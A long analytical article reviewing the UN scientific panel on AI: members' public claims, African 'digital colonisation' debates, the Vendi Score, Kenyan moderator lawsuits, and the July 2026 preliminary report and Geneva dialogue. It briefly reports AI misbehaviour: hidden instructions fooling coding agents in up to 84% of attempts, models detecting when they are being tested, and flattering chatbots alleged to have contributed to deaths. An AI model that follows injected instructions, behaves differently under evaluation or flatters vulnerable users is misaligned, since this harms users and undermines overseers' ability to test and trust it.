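Rokach was less impressed by AI's creativity. He wrote that it is very good at interpolation, or blending existing ideas, but "struggles with true extrapolation", meaning the creation of wholly new concepts without human intervention. He also said that it lacks consciousness and any internal drive to come up with new ideas.

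This was a fairly conventional view in early 2026. Bengio and colleagues wrote that most experts agreed AI couldn't solve maths and science problems that need "novel insight".

It did not last the year. On 23 November, Anthropic and then OpenAI released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that had been open since the late 1970s. The conjecture is, roughly, that computing a certain quantity from a table of numbers takes impractically many additions and multiplications as the table grows. Both proofs have versions that a computer can check. In the same month, AI helped produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers.

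On 23 November, the computer scientists Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a faster method for finding the set of links with the lowest total weight that connects all the points in a network, a problem that had been open for decades. They said that AI had generated the main ideas entirely, and that they had then verified, simplified and clarified them.

Like most proofs by people, these proofs combine existing techniques in new ways. Rokach could therefore call them interpolation, but a definition of novelty that excluded them would also exclude nearly all of mathematics. His point about an internal drive holds up better, since people had posed all these problems long before and chosen them as worth solving. The proofs also have no bearing on whether AI is conscious.

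The mistake matters for the rest of his article because he used the claim to argue that people remain "indispensable". He also argued that people still need to check what AI agents produce and coordinate their work, and that cheaper software may increase demand so much that engineers end up with more to do. Those arguments may be right, but they can no longer rely on the assumption that new ideas will always come from people.

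### Raising red flags in time

Rokach told JNS that the Panel should write scholarly assessments but also follow AI in real time and "raise red flags in a timely manner". His university, Ben-Gurion University, called the Panel a global "early warning system" when it announced his appointment.

Neither phrase comes from the resolution, and the Panel has no staff watching AI systems around the clock. The thematic briefs are the obvious way for the Panel to warn people quickly, because it can publish them without waiting for the yearly report.

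The preliminary report gives a good reason for wanting early warnings. According to the United Nations' summary, clear evidence may come too late for governments to act on. Bengio and colleagues had described the same dilemma.

Warning earlier means accepting weaker evidence and more false alarms, and Rokach didn't say how much evidence a red flag should need or who should decide to raise one. The Panel's search for consensus makes early warning harder, because negotiating over wording takes time. The Panel could address this by stating in its briefs how confident members are and what evidence would change their minds. It could then raise a concern early and withdraw it later without much embarrassment.

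Rokach's own article shows why speed isn't enough. Its figure for Ethiopian culture was two years old and left out an important detail, and its claim about new ideas was out of date within eight months. The virology claim and the warning about tests have held up much better. Forty people checking one another's drafts should catch more of these problems than one person writing for a newspaper, which is probably the best argument for tolerating the Panel's slower process.

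### Encouraged by Israel, but not its representative

Rokach told JNS that Israel's foreign ministry had told him about the call for candidates and stressed why he should apply, despite recent "friction" between Israel and the UN. But he said that he wasn't a candidate from the Israeli government, and that the UN had emphasised that he didn't represent the state.

These statements are compatible. Encouraging someone to fill in a form is a weaker step than nominating them, and even a formal nomination wouldn't have made him a delegate. His university, however, announced that he would be "Israel's sole representative" on the Panel. It probably meant only that he was the one Israeli among the forty members, but a reader could easily think he speaks for the country.

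JNS reported that Rokach thought it critical for Israel to have a place on the Panel, and his article, which identifies him as a member, discusses how Israel can keep its competitive edge. He is free to hold and publish such views, and nothing he told JNS suggests that the ministry asked him for anything after he applied. One member's account isn't enough to show whether governments influence members in less visible ways. Rokach's priorities, at least, aren't specific to Israel, since wrong prescriptions and cyberattacks worry governments everywhere.

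## Adji Bousso Dieng's warning of "digital colonisation" in Africa

Adji Bousso Dieng, the Panel's Senegalese member, was more concerned than Rokach with who controls AI systems and less with how they might misbehave. In early April 2026 she told the French public broadcaster Radio France Internationale that Africa needed its own AI or it would stay dependent on others. She argued that Africa imports most of the AI it uses and that developers train these systems mainly on Western data. She also objected that Africans label data for the industry for low pay and under harmful conditions, and that companies use African data without compensation, and she called this "digital colonisation".

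Dieng comes from Kaolack in Senegal and leads Vertaix, a Princeton laboratory that combines AI with the natural sciences. TIME's *Adji Bousso Dieng* also lists her as a research scientist at Google DeepMind, so she has first-hand knowledge of at least one large foreign developer.

### Whose warning it was

Dieng was speaking for herself, but not every outlet made that clear. Brandcom's *AI Set To Fuel Africa’s Digital Colonization, UN Panel Warns* (2026) reported on 7 April that the Panel had issued "a stark warning", but supported this only with quotations from her. The Panel had published nothing by then, and its members had not yet met in person. Capital Ethiopia's *AI is fuelling the ‘Digital Colonisation’ of Africa, warns UN Scientist* (2026) has a more accurate headline, although Dieng doesn't work for the UN.

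The Panel's preliminary report in July covered several of the topics she raised, including language, computing power and reliance on foreign systems. It doesn't use the word "colonisation", and it mentions data labelling only among the gaps in the evidence.

Seydina Moussa Ndiaye, a Senegalese member of the UN's Advisory Body, had given a similar warning in January 2024, saying, "The biggest threat for me is colonization." The word "digital" came from the headline of the interview, UN News' *AI expert warns of 'digital colonization' in Africa* (2024). Ndiaye feared that multinationals would impose their products across the continent and leave no room for local ones. He said they already owned most of the data generated in Africa, and that foreign developers might test untried technology on Africans. He didn't mention data labellers, who are central to Dieng's warning.

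Other writers have taken the comparison with colonial rule further. In *Artificial intelligence, digital colonialism, and the implications for Africa's future development*, Salami (2024) starts from the power nineteenth-century colonisers held over African labour and territory, and argues that another form of colonial rule persists. *Epistemic scramble*, a commentary in The Guardian Nigeria, calls AI the start of a fourth wave of foreign exploitation.

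The comparison with colonialism describes trade better than it describes power. Raw material and cheap labour leave Africa, and finished products are sold back to it. But African governments can pass laws, refuse contracts and take companies to court. How well they can do so in practice is a large part of the disagreement.

### Imported systems and computing power

The claim that Africa imports most of its AI is almost certainly right. According to the United Nations text of the preliminary report, American institutions produced 59 notable AI models in 2025, Chinese institutions produced 35, and the rest of the world produced 13. These figures show where developers build models, not which ones Africans use, but there are very few African models to choose from.

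Computing power is just as concentrated. In 2025 the United States had 75% of the capacity in the 500 largest known AI computing clusters, and China had 15%. Europe, Japan, the Gulf states, Africa and the rest of the world shared the remaining 10%. Emmanuel Elolo Agbenonwossi, a consultant who helped write Guinea's national AI strategy, said in Ecofin Agency's *Africa Risks Becoming a Testing Ground, Not a Builder* (2026) that Guinea had no supercomputing capacity. He also said Africa has 17% of the world's people but produces less than 1% of AI technologies, though he didn't explain how the technologies were counted.

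A researcher in Dakar can rent time on a computer in Virginia, often more cheaply than she could run one at home. This becomes a problem if the supplier raises the price or a government orders the supplier to stop providing access. The Panel's members had this in mind when they mentioned "the coercive power of withdrawing compute support".

Countries outside Africa also depend on foreign AI. The Panel found that many advanced economies lack the expertise to assess the most capable models, and most can't build them. These economies presumably have more bargaining power than African countries, since a company would rather lose its customers in Guinea than those in Germany.

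Some imports also create less dependence than others. Several developers, including Meta and the Chinese companies Alibaba and DeepSeek, release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. An African hospital could run such a model on its own machines and keep its patients' records there, and the developer couldn't switch the model off. But the developer also couldn't see or stop misuse.

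### Western data and African languages

Dieng told RFI that the most powerful systems learn mainly from Western data, "which does not reflect the diversity of populations". This is difficult to check directly because developers decide how much to disclose about their training data. The description probably fits American models better than Chinese ones. Nigerians and Kenyans also write a good deal of English text, so not all of it is Western.

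The indirect evidence from model performance mostly supports her. People speak more than 7,000 languages, and the Panel found that even models built for dozens of them work well in only a few. It also cited research co-written by Panel member Anna Korhonen, estimating that over 1,000 languages have the social and digital foundations for inclusion in AI but remain unserved. If that is right, a shortage of text can't fully explain why these languages are left out. Developers have also had little commercial reason to include them.

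The Panel's most worrying examples come from Tigrinya, which seven to nine million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia. Machine translation turned "smallpox" into "syphilis" and "gonorrhoea" into "diabetes". In text telling patients what they had received, it also turned intravenous antibiotics into intravenous insecticides. These examples don't show how often a system makes such mistakes, but a clinic could not safely rely on a translator that makes them at all.

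The Panel says the gap between widely and less widely used languages is "not narrowing". But GPT-4.1 did somewhat better in Amharic than GPT-4 had on the everyday questions about Ethiopia that Rokach cited, though still far worse than on the American questions.

One comparison in the preliminary report supports Dieng's case for local systems more directly. An AI assistant in a national health app was 93% accurate in assessing how urgently patients needed care, while a comparable foreign product was 85% accurate. The report doesn't name the country, and a single comparison can't show that local systems are usually better.

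### The Vendi Score

Dieng has also worked on measuring how diverse a dataset is. The interview refers to her "20-10 score", very probably a mishearing of "Vendi Score", because the French *vingt-dix* ("twenty-ten") sounds much like "Vendi". In *The Vendi Score*, Friedman and Dieng (2022) took the name from "von Neumann diversity", which is named after a kind of entropy used in quantum physics.

They adapted the measure from ecology. A forest with ten equally common species has a diversity of ten, but if nearly every tree belongs to one species, its diversity is close to one. Ecologists call this the effective number of species. It is the exponential of entropy, which measures how evenly the trees are spread among the species.

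Friedman and Dieng start from how similar the items are, because sentences and pictures don't come sorted into species. The user chooses a similarity function, which gives 1 for two identical items and 0 for two items with nothing in common. For a collection of n items, the similarities between all pairs form a matrix K with n rows and n columns.

The next step is to divide K by n and find the eigenvalues of the result. These are n numbers that add up to 1. Roughly speaking, each is the share of the collection that lies in one independent direction. The similarity function has to meet a technical condition (it must be positive semidefinite), which ensures that none of the eigenvalues is negative. If the eigenvalues are λ₁ to λₙ, then:

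Vendi Score = exp(−(λ₁ log λ₁ + … + λₙ log λₙ))

Here log is the natural logarithm, and an eigenvalue of zero adds nothing to the sum.

If two items have a similarity of 0.5, the rows of K are (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1). Dividing by two gives (0.5, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.5), a matrix with eigenvalues 0.75 and 0.25. These contribute about 0.216 and 0.347 to the entropy, for a total of about 0.562. The exponential of 0.562 is about 1.75, so the two items count as about 1.75 different items.

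| Similarity of the two items | Eigenvalues | Vendi Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 and 0.25 | 1.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.95 and 0.05 | 1.22 |
| 1 | 1 and 0 | 1 |

An older approach averages how different the items are from one another. For collections of two, four and eight equally common and completely different kinds of item, that average is 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, so it rises by less each time the number of kinds doubles. The Vendi Score for each collection equals the number of kinds, which is 2, 4 and 8.

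The Vendi Score can quantify Dieng's complaint about training data. A simple example treats sentences in the same language as identical and sentences in different languages as having nothing in common. If 99% of a collection's sentences are in English and 1% are in Wolof, the most widely spoken language in Senegal, the score is 1.06, barely above the 1 for English alone. A developer could truthfully say that this collection includes Wolof, even though the Wolof adds little diversity. The score rises to 1.38 when the split is 90% to 10%, and reaches 2 only when it is even.

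A follow-up paper, *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023), offers scores that differ in how much weight they give rare items. It recommends low-"order" versions for measuring diversity. At order 0.1, the collection with 1% Wolof scores 1.72, so anyone who quotes a Vendi Score should say which version they used.

The choice of similarity function matters even more. If it relies on a language model that handles Wolof poorly, it may rate very different Wolof sentences as nearly the same, and the score will understate their diversity. The score also doesn't measure quality, since a set of unrelated nonsense sentences would score very high, and Friedman and Dieng advise using it alongside a measure that does. Outsiders can apply it to a model's output, but not to training data that a company keeps private.

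### Data labellers and the Kenyan courts

Data labellers mark examples so that a model can learn from them, for instance by sorting violent passages from harmless ones. According to Brandcom, Dieng described Kenyan firms where workers label sensitive and sometimes traumatic material without legal safeguards or fair pay. The journalist Billy Perrigo had already reported in January 2023 that Sama, an outsourcing firm with an office in Nairobi, had paid Kenyans less than $2 an hour to label descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for OpenAI.

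The main court cases in Kenya concern a related job, content moderation. The workers, employed through Sama, reviewed posts for Facebook, which Meta owns. According to Computer Weekly, the African Content Moderators Union, which 150 workers founded, also represents data labellers.

Daniel Motaung, a former moderator, brought the first case, alleging that the company exploited him and his colleagues and damaged their mental health. About 185 others brought a second case over losing their jobs and sought $1.6 billion, according to ABC News' *Facebook loses jurisdiction appeal in Kenyan court*. allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026) reports that the allegations in the two cases include human trafficking, union busting and unfair dismissal. Facebook and Sama have defended their employment practices.

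Meta first argued that Kenyan courts had no authority over it. In June 2022 its lawyers asked the court to dismiss Motaung's case because Meta was not registered in Kenya, according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre. The labour court refused in February 2023, and the Court of Appeal rejected Meta's appeals in both cases in September 2024. The labour court had also ruled in June 2023 that Meta was the moderators' "principal" employer, even though Meta had hired them through a contractor, according to DW's *Kenya*.

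On 27 April 2026, about three weeks after Dieng's interview, allAfrica reported that the labour court had ruled in favour of 187 former moderators against Meta and Sama, according to Ground News' *Kenya* (2026).

The ruling supports Dieng's complaint about how the industry treats its African workers, but it counts against the claim that they have no legal safeguards. Kenyan judges applied Kenyan labour law to one of the world's largest companies, which also does not fit well with the word "colonisation". Still, a right that takes years to enforce is much less useful to people without a salary or a visa. The moderators waited almost three years after the court called Meta their principal employer. Many came from other African countries, and according to a Kenyan report that the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre cites, dismissal could have forced them to leave Kenya and so lose access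 to its courts.

Building African AI would not by itself solve this problem. African developers need labelled data too, and they have less money to pay for it. Labour law is a more direct remedy, though a country that enforces it strictly may lose the work to a cheaper neighbour. A minimum standard across several countries would reduce that risk, which is one of the better arguments for the cooperation Dieng wants.

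### Payment for African data

Dieng's complaint about unpaid data is harder to assess, partly because it is in tension with her complaint about Western data. If developers train their models mainly on Western material, African material presumably adds little to the models' value, and a payment based on its contribution would be small. American and European writers have also complained that AI companies used their work without paying.

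The two complaints are easier to reconcile if they refer to different kinds of data. A model may learn little from African websites while a company profits from African medical images, phone records or speech recordings, which can be valuable because they are scarce. Ndiaye's point about ownership matters here because a government can't easily charge for data that a foreign company already holds on servers abroad.

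It is also unclear who should receive the money. Paying each person whose sentence appears in a dataset would usually cost more to administer than the payment was worth. Paying governments would be simpler, but the people who produced the data might never benefit. Dieng did not answer these questions in her interview, at least as other outlets reported it. The Panel could help by finding out what data companies collect and what they earn from it. Its preliminary report says the supply chain, including the collection and labelling of data, needs "further investigation".

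### Her remedy and its cost

Dieng wanted African countries to do more than talk about unity. "We need practical collaboration across the continent in technology," she said. Shared languages are one reason to collaborate. Hausa and Swahili, for example, each have speakers in several countries, and it would be wasteful for every government to pay for its own speech recogniser.

A shared project could not come close to matching the leading companies' spending. The preliminary report projects that five American companies will invest about $770 billion in infrastructure in 2026. The $3 billion global fund that Guterres proposed in Delhi equals about a day and a half of that spending, and it is meant for all developing countries.

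Supporters of cooperation reply that Africa doesn't need to match them. On the Senegalese news site Seneweb, Toumbou (2026) quotes a researcher who urged readers not to believe that it is too expensive, and argued that countries could do it "at least partially" by building a common foundation and then adapting it to each society. Saurabh Garg, a speaker in Digital Watch's *The Foundation of AI Democratizing Compute Data Infrastructure*, similarly thought that countries should concentrate on models and skills first and might acquire the infrastructure over time.

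Some of the Panel's other African members have been doing this kind of work for years. Vukosi Marivate of South Africa co-founded Masakhane, a network of researchers who build datasets and tools for African languages, and the Deep Learning Indaba, a yearly gathering of African AI researchers. He also co-founded Lelapa AI, which released InkubaLM, a small language model for five African languages, in 2024. A model that size can't do most of what a leading chatbot does, but it costs far less to train and run. Datasets may be an even better investment, because good isiZulu recordings will still be useful when today's models are obsolete.

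Dieng's argument applies less clearly to the work of Girmaw Abebe Tadesse of Ethiopia. His laboratory in Kenya develops AI with governments, non-profits and universities, but Microsoft funds it. People could reasonably disagree about whether this arrangement makes Africa more or less dependent.

African governments already have a common plan on paper, the African Union's *Stratégie Continentale sur l'Intelligence Artificielle* (2024). Six French-speaking countries have also adopted shared guidelines on ethical AI, according to AI4D, a research programme. Agbenonwossi thinks such continental frameworks are too often symbolic, because few have funding, a timetable or a means of evaluation. In Guinea alone, he and his colleagues found more than 45 active strategies, each tied to a different donor and some contradicting one another. Donors wanted Guinea's AI strategy to last three years, but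 the drafters proposed ten, with a target of training 5,000 engineers.

His strongest argument for cooperation is that a larger market would attract investment. He says that no serious investor will put much money into a country where fewer than 500,000 people are online, but that West Africa's regional bloc, ECOWAS, could offer a single market of 400 million. To create that market, its members would need shared infrastructure, compatible payment systems and digital identities that work across borders.

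Agbenonwossi also describes how a shared institution can go wrong, using the example of Afrinic, the registry that allocates internet addresses in Africa and one of the few pieces of digital infrastructure that Africans built together. He says a private operator bribed an employee to obtain millions of its addresses, then filed about 50 lawsuits when the registry tried to take them back. The litigation froze Afrinic's accounts and kept it from renewing its board until elections in September 2025. A shared African model or data bank would be at least as valuable, and its founders would need to give it stronger legal protection.

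### Using imported systems now

Imported systems are already available, and some help. Despite his fears, Ndiaye thought AI could ease the shortage of health workers in Africa. According to the preliminary report, health workers in Rwanda responded well to an AI application that gave clinical support and translated to and from Kinyarwanda, and studies in Kenya found better outcomes with similar support in English. In one 2025 study at Penda Health, a Kenyan clinic chain, clinicians with an assistant built on an OpenAI model made 16% fewer diagnostic errors than those without it.

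A patient with pneumonia in Nairobi gains nothing from waiting ten years for a Kenyan model. This is a serious objection to holding back from foreign AI, though Dieng doesn't appear to have asked countries to do that. It's a weaker objection to building local systems alongside foreign ones. The Kenyan result came from clinicians working in English, and the Tigrinya mistranslations suggest that the same kind of tool could be dangerous elsewhere. Someone has to adapt and test it in each language, which requires people like those Marivate's projects bring together.

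In the longer term, early imports could make local alternatives impossible. Once a health ministry has trained its staff on a foreign system and stored its records there, a local company may never find a first customer. A ministry can limit this risk by buying systems that let it export its data and change supplier, and by choosing open-weight models where they are good enough. It also needs staff who can check what it has bought. Agbenonwossi says data centres likewise do little for a country's independence if nobody there can audit them.

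## The preliminary report of July 2026 and the Geneva dialogue

On 1 July 2026 the Panel published its preliminary report, whose main finding is that AI is improving faster than people can test or govern it. The report contains no experiments by the members and covers subjects from cyberattacks to crop forecasts in fewer than 50 pages.

In the first of the report's four parts, the panel explains why it thinks AI differs from earlier technologies. One reason is the speed of adoption. According to the report, the World Wide Web needed about 15 years to bring a billion people online, while ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. The comparison is a little unfair, since 100 million is only a tenth of a billion and ChatGPT's users already had the internet, but the growth was still remarkable.

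Another reason is that language models produce fluent text more easily than true text. A model learns to transform sentences, for instance by changing a name, a place or a tense. Swapping one person's name for another's in a true sentence keeps it grammatical but may make it false. Readers often take confident wording as a sign of accuracy, which matters because about one in four chatbot conversations reportedly concerns health.

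The other three parts contain the eight cross-cutting findings, the working groups' chapters, and a short account of gaps and next steps.

### The seven domains and how sure the members were

The IPCC attaches standard terms such as "high confidence" to its findings. The Panel has no such scale, so readers have to judge its confidence from the wording. The last column of the table gives such a judgment for each chapter.

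| Domain | Main finding | Evidence | Apparent confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI science | Progress hasn't slowed, and tests and rules lag behind it | An index of about 40 tests has risen 15.3 points a year since April 2024, up from 8.1 | High on past growth, lower on whether it is accelerating |
| Science, health, education, agriculture | AI built for a single task brings real gains under the right local conditions | AI helped screen over 600,000 people in India for diabetic eye disease | High, with conditions |
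| Economy | Gains aren't automatic, and it is unclear who will receive them | Forecasts run from under 1% more productivity in ten years to a tenfold rise in output | Low |
| Security and environment | AI helps attackers and is itself a target | Hidden instructions fooled coding agents in up to 84% of attempts | High on security, low on the environment |
| Human rights and democracy | AI can persuade people whether or not its claims are true | Extra training made models up to 51% more persuasive | High on experiments, mixed on elections |
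| Culture and child safety | Use of chatbots for emotional support has outrun the safety evidence | At least 24% of American adults use them this way, and studies found harmful responses in 9% of interactions | High on use, low on long-term effects |
| Governance | Over 40 types of governance instrument exist, but few come with evidence that they work | The Panel's own inventory | High that the evidence is thin |

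The lack of a scale causes problems when the same claim appears twice. The members first mention "documented cases of elections being heavily influenced" by deepfakes, which are realistic fake recordings or images. In a later box on elections, they say experts disagree about such cases, which "may point to a recurring pattern". In the summary, they link flattering chatbots to "documented deaths", but in the chapter they explain that families allege this link in lawsuits. In both cases, the later version is more careful and more reliable.

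Some of the numbers also change between sections. In the summary, over 60% of jobs in 2018 were new since 1945. In the economics chapter, the figure is roughly 60%, the starting year is 1940, and the claim applies only to the United States. In a survey of economists and other experts, the median forecast for productivity growth by 2030 was 1.2% a year. In the main text, this is AI's contribution, but in the footnote it is growth from all causes, which is a much weaker claim about AI. Such mistakes are to be expected in a report that forty people wrote in about six weeks, and the members can fix them in 2027.

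### Capabilities and safeguards

The members support their claim about speed mainly with test scores. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 questions that experts designed to be hard for AI, the top score rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. On GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science, the best models scored 36% in 2023 and now score about 95%. On FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, the top score rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% in 2026.

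The members also cite work by METR, an American research group that measures the length of software tasks an AI agent can complete, based on how long a skilled person would take. They report that this length was doubling every four to seven months, and that at this rate agents would "soon" handle tasks that take programmers days or weeks.

In the report's chart of METR's results, the doubling time falls from 6.6 to 4.6 months after October 2024, so progress on these tasks was already speeding up before the Panel existed.

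AI also contributes to AI research. The members cited a test in which agents beat human researchers on tasks of up to two hours but did less well on eight-hour tasks, and they warned that newer models had probably surpassed these results. They added that AI developers reportedly use AI to generate 75% of their new code, which some forecasters expect to speed up progress further. The members nevertheless listed self-improving AI as a "long-term" development, without giving a date.

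The exam scores are a weaker guide to AI's abilities now than they were in July. AI has now proved conjectures that had been open for decades, which is well beyond any exam with known answers. The 45% on Humanity's Last Exam is almost certainly out of date. The scores of 95% and 88% leave little room for improvement, so those tests can no longer show how much better the newest models are. The members make this point, and add that models may have memorised published answers and that some can detect when someone is testing them.

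The members rely on controlled experiments for evidence on persuasion. In one, a model that researchers had optimised to persuade shifted opposition voters by up to 25 percentage points. Voters in a real campaign also hear from the other side and can stop reading, so the effect of chatbots on an election may be much smaller.

The strongest example of capabilities outrunning safeguards comes from cybersecurity. In April 2026 Anthropic's Mythos model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine with two malformed packets of data. It also found a 16-year-old flaw in widely used video software, in code that automated tools had run five million times without noticing anything. With such models, the makers of the Firefox browser went from fixing 20 to 30 security bugs a month to fixing 423 in April. (The members call this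 a 1,000% surge, but even from 30 the increase is about 1,300%.)

These discoveries can help defenders repair software and attackers break into it. The main safeguard was Anthropic's decision to limit access to its own model, under risk thresholds that it had set itself and that no outsider verified. This safeguard may not last long, because other developers could soon have similar models. On CyberGym, which tests whether agents can reproduce known security flaws, the best score rose from 22.6% to 83.1% in a year.

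The members discuss three ways to improve testing. Evaluators can replace fixed exams with realistic tasks that change, watch how systems behave after release, or examine what happens inside a model. To look inside a model, researchers can train a second program on its internal activity to predict whether the model is being honest. Most of this work depends on access from developers. An outside evaluator can't examine the inside of a closed model unless the developer allows it, and developers also hold most of the data on how people use their systems.

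### Who benefits and who is in control

More than a billion people use chatbots every week, but a quarter of the world's population is still offline. The members argue that even those with access won't benefit equally, because a tool's usefulness depends on what else is available to them. In the Indian screening programme, for example, an existing network of clinics could treat the patients whom the AI identified. Without the clinics, these patients would have had nowhere to get treatment after learning that they were going blind.

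The members compare this to electricity, which reached factories decades before it made them much more productive, because owners first had to redesign them around electric motors. If AI follows the same pattern, a rich country with trained staff and good records will benefit first, even if a poorer one has the same chatbot.

The evidence on jobs is weaker than the members suggest. American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI saw a relative fall in employment of about 15%, while Danish data show almost no effect on employment, hours or wages. The members take this as evidence that the same technology has different effects under different institutions. But the American result is for one age group in the most exposed jobs, and the Danish one is for workers more generally, so the results could differ even if both countries had identical institutions.

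Both countries are also rich, as are most of the places economists have studied. The members warn that policy based on this research may not suit the countries where two-thirds of the world's workers live. Their own chapter relies on the same research, so much the same warning applies to it.

The preliminary report describes concentration among companies as well as the shares of computing power and models held by the United States and China. Private companies produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025. A single company also has at least 80% of the world market at each of three earlier stages: ASML in the machines that print the most advanced chips, TSMC in making those chips, and NVIDIA in designing them. ASML is European and TSMC is based in East Asia, so no country controls the whole chain, and even the United States depends on others.

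The members argue that concentration matters because a dominant firm can charge high prices and because decisions about safeguards and release "sit inside private firms". It could also affect taxes, because if AI shifts income from workers to the owners of a few companies abroad, a government that relies on taxing wages will collect less just as more people need its help. This is a more specific version of the worry about dependence that Dieng raised in April.

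The members suggest that coalitions of countries might pool their data, money, computing power and talent. They also recognise that open-weight models offer more independence but are easier to misuse. The report contains no estimate of the size of either effect, so a government has little basis for weighing one against the other.

This part of the report repeats the Advisory Body's 2024 count of 118 countries, mostly in the global South, that are not engaged in major discussions of AI governance. That number needs updating, because delegations from 163 countries were in Geneva discussing AI governance within a week of the report's release.

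### The evidence gap

In the fourth part, the members name seven areas in which they can't yet draw confident conclusions: economy-wide productivity, jobs, chemical and biological misuse, the environment, the AI supply chain, the effectiveness of governance, and the effects of AI on individuals and society.

Part of the reason is that research takes time. According to UN Transcripts, Bengio said at the launch that studies of AI's effect on jobs tend to be old because each takes a year or two. The models have changed by the time the results appear.

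In their chapter on education, the members describe a trial that shows what this means for a government. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, so an education ministry that wanted rules for the new school year had about six months to decide whether students could use it for mathematics. The ministry could draw on teachers' opinions and software companies' sales material, but good studies of how GPT-4 affected learning did not yet exist.

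That autumn, researchers studied nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye and gave some of them AI tools based on GPT-4. They circulated the results in July 2024, 16 months after the model's release, and a journal published them in 2025. On practice problems, students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better than students without AI, and those whose chatbot gave step-by-step hints did 127% better. But on a later test of what they had learned, students who had relied on the ordinary chatbot did worse than those who had never had it. The version with hints reduced this harm.

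If a ministry had banned chatbots in September 2023, it would have prevented the harm but also kept students from a tutor that helped them practise, while allowing chatbots would have let a whole year group learn less than it appeared to. Waiting a few weeks for early results would have made things worse, because the ministry would have seen practice scores rise by almost half and would probably have approved the ordinary chatbot.

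By the time the results arrived, OpenAI had released a newer model, so the ministry would have had to guess whether they still applied. They probably did, since the problem seems to have come from students letting the model do their thinking, which a better model makes easier. But that is an inference about the cause, and the trial didn't test the newer model.

The ministry's best choice in 2023 was probably to allow chatbots in some schools for a year, test the students without them at the end, and keep the right to stop. It could do this because the decision was reversible. But once a developer publishes an open-weight model, nobody can recall the copies, and a government that discovers a serious danger a year later can only try to limit the damage. This is a good reason to ask for more evidence before an irreversible step than before a reversible one, a distinction the members mention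 only briefly.

At the launch, a reporter asked what would help close the gap. Bengio wanted more money for research outside the companies that build AI. Ressa wanted independent evaluators and official statisticians to have access to developers' data, a common standard for reporting energy and water use, and more countries to be able to make such measurements. All of this would help, but faster data would not have been enough for the ministry, because usage records would have shown students solving more problems, and only a test without the chatbot revealed that they had learned less.

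### What the co-chairs said at the launch

The UN's press release was more strongly worded than the report itself. It begins with the warning that safeguards "cannot keep pace" with AI (United Nations, 2026). The panel's members wrote that evaluation methods and governance frameworks "are not keeping pace", which leaves open the possibility that they could. They also called the evidence dilemma "serious but not insurmountable".

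Ressa went furthest beyond the report. In the press release, she described the risks "to societies, to security, and to our species" as "too high". The members wrote that poor risk management "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", but they didn't mention a threat to the human species, and whether a risk is too high depends on values as well as evidence. Ressa also told reporters that progress "is accelerating", while the members wrote that it was "potentially accelerating" and, in the summary, accelerating "in some areas". The chart of METR's results supports her claim about progress, at least for software tasks.

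Bengio's statement was closer to the text. He said that science "currently cannot guarantee" that more capable AI won't cause catastrophic harm. The preliminary report makes the narrower claim that there are no scientific guarantees that AI agents will follow instructions, though it discusses catastrophe in the same paragraph. Bengio's claim is hard to dispute but fairly weak, because it doesn't indicate how likely the harm is.

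The report's chapter on AI science describes the field as advancing towards networks of agents "and, ultimately, self-improving systems", as if this were settled. Bengio was more cautious, calling self-improving AI "just one plausible scenario" and saying that progress might also stall.

Amandeep Gill, whose office coordinates the secretariat, said in the press release that the report's account of unequal benefits was now "independently verified". This is too strong, because the panel's members are independent experts who reviewed other people's studies but didn't repeat them.

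Several reporters asked for recommendations. Gabriel Elizondo of Al Jazeera asked why the Panel hadn't proposed an international body to examine new models before release. He said the American government had just restored access to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable 5, after withdrawing it. Bengio replied that making recommendations was not the Panel's role.

The report is slightly less restrained than that answer. The Panel's members wrote that AI agents are a change that "demands action" and that "legal incentives are needed" to make companies build safer systems. They called moving from moderating content to regulating the systems that spread it the "most urgent governance shift required". Ressa described this as the report's strongest directional claim. They also called a UN-based platform "one promising option" for regular talks between governments, scientists and AI companies. A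 government could accept all of the Panel's evidence and still reject each of these ideas, so they come close to the prescriptions that the resolution rules out.

### The reception in Geneva

The Panel released the report on a Wednesday and the Global Dialogue opened the following Monday, so governments had little time to study it. The Panel's web page offered the summary in all six official UN languages but the full text only in English and French. Delegates who worked in Arabic, Chinese, Russian or Spanish therefore had the main claims without most of the evidence for them.

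The Panel had an hour on the first morning, right after the opening ceremony. According to the programme in UN Transcripts' *Setting the Scene*, the co-chairs would present the report, and other members, governments and outside groups would then offer "brief reflections". An hour was enough to introduce the 46-page report but not to take detailed questions about it. The rest of the two days was given to speeches by governments and discussions of opportunities, unequal access, safety and human rights.

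Bengio used the occasion to say that "concentrated commercial and geopolitical interests" were largely dictating the speed and direction of AI, according to ITU. Guterres named the speed of development and the concentration of power among his main lessons from the report. He then set out four priorities of his own, which IISD lists as safety, red lines, capacity and transparency. Red lines are uses or behaviours of AI that governments would forbid, a policy choice the Panel had left to others.

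Kirti Vardhan Singh, a junior foreign minister, led India's delegation to Geneva, according to *India Leads at UN's First Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026). India had told the co-chairs in June that risks should not become the Panel's sole focus. The report meets this standard only moderately well. Of its eight cross-cutting findings, one is mainly about how to obtain AI's benefits, and most of the others concern risks or inequality. The members had promised a "balanced" report, by which they meant one that judged evidence without a bias towards optimism or pessimism. That doesn't require equal space for opportunities and risks, and if researchers have found more evidence of one than of the other, equal space would misrepresent the evidence.

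The Dialogue's co-chairs, Egriselda López and Rein Tammsaar, gave opportunities a prominent place in their September summary. According to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the first area of agreement they observed was that AI holds significant promise, provided that its opportunities are "weighed against its risks" and that countries build "capacity, not access alone". India could be fairly content with this, and so could the Panel, which had made the same distinction between access and capacity. But the summary doesn't prove that the Panel's report changed anyone's mind, because developing countries had been asking for help with capacity since the 2025 negotiations.

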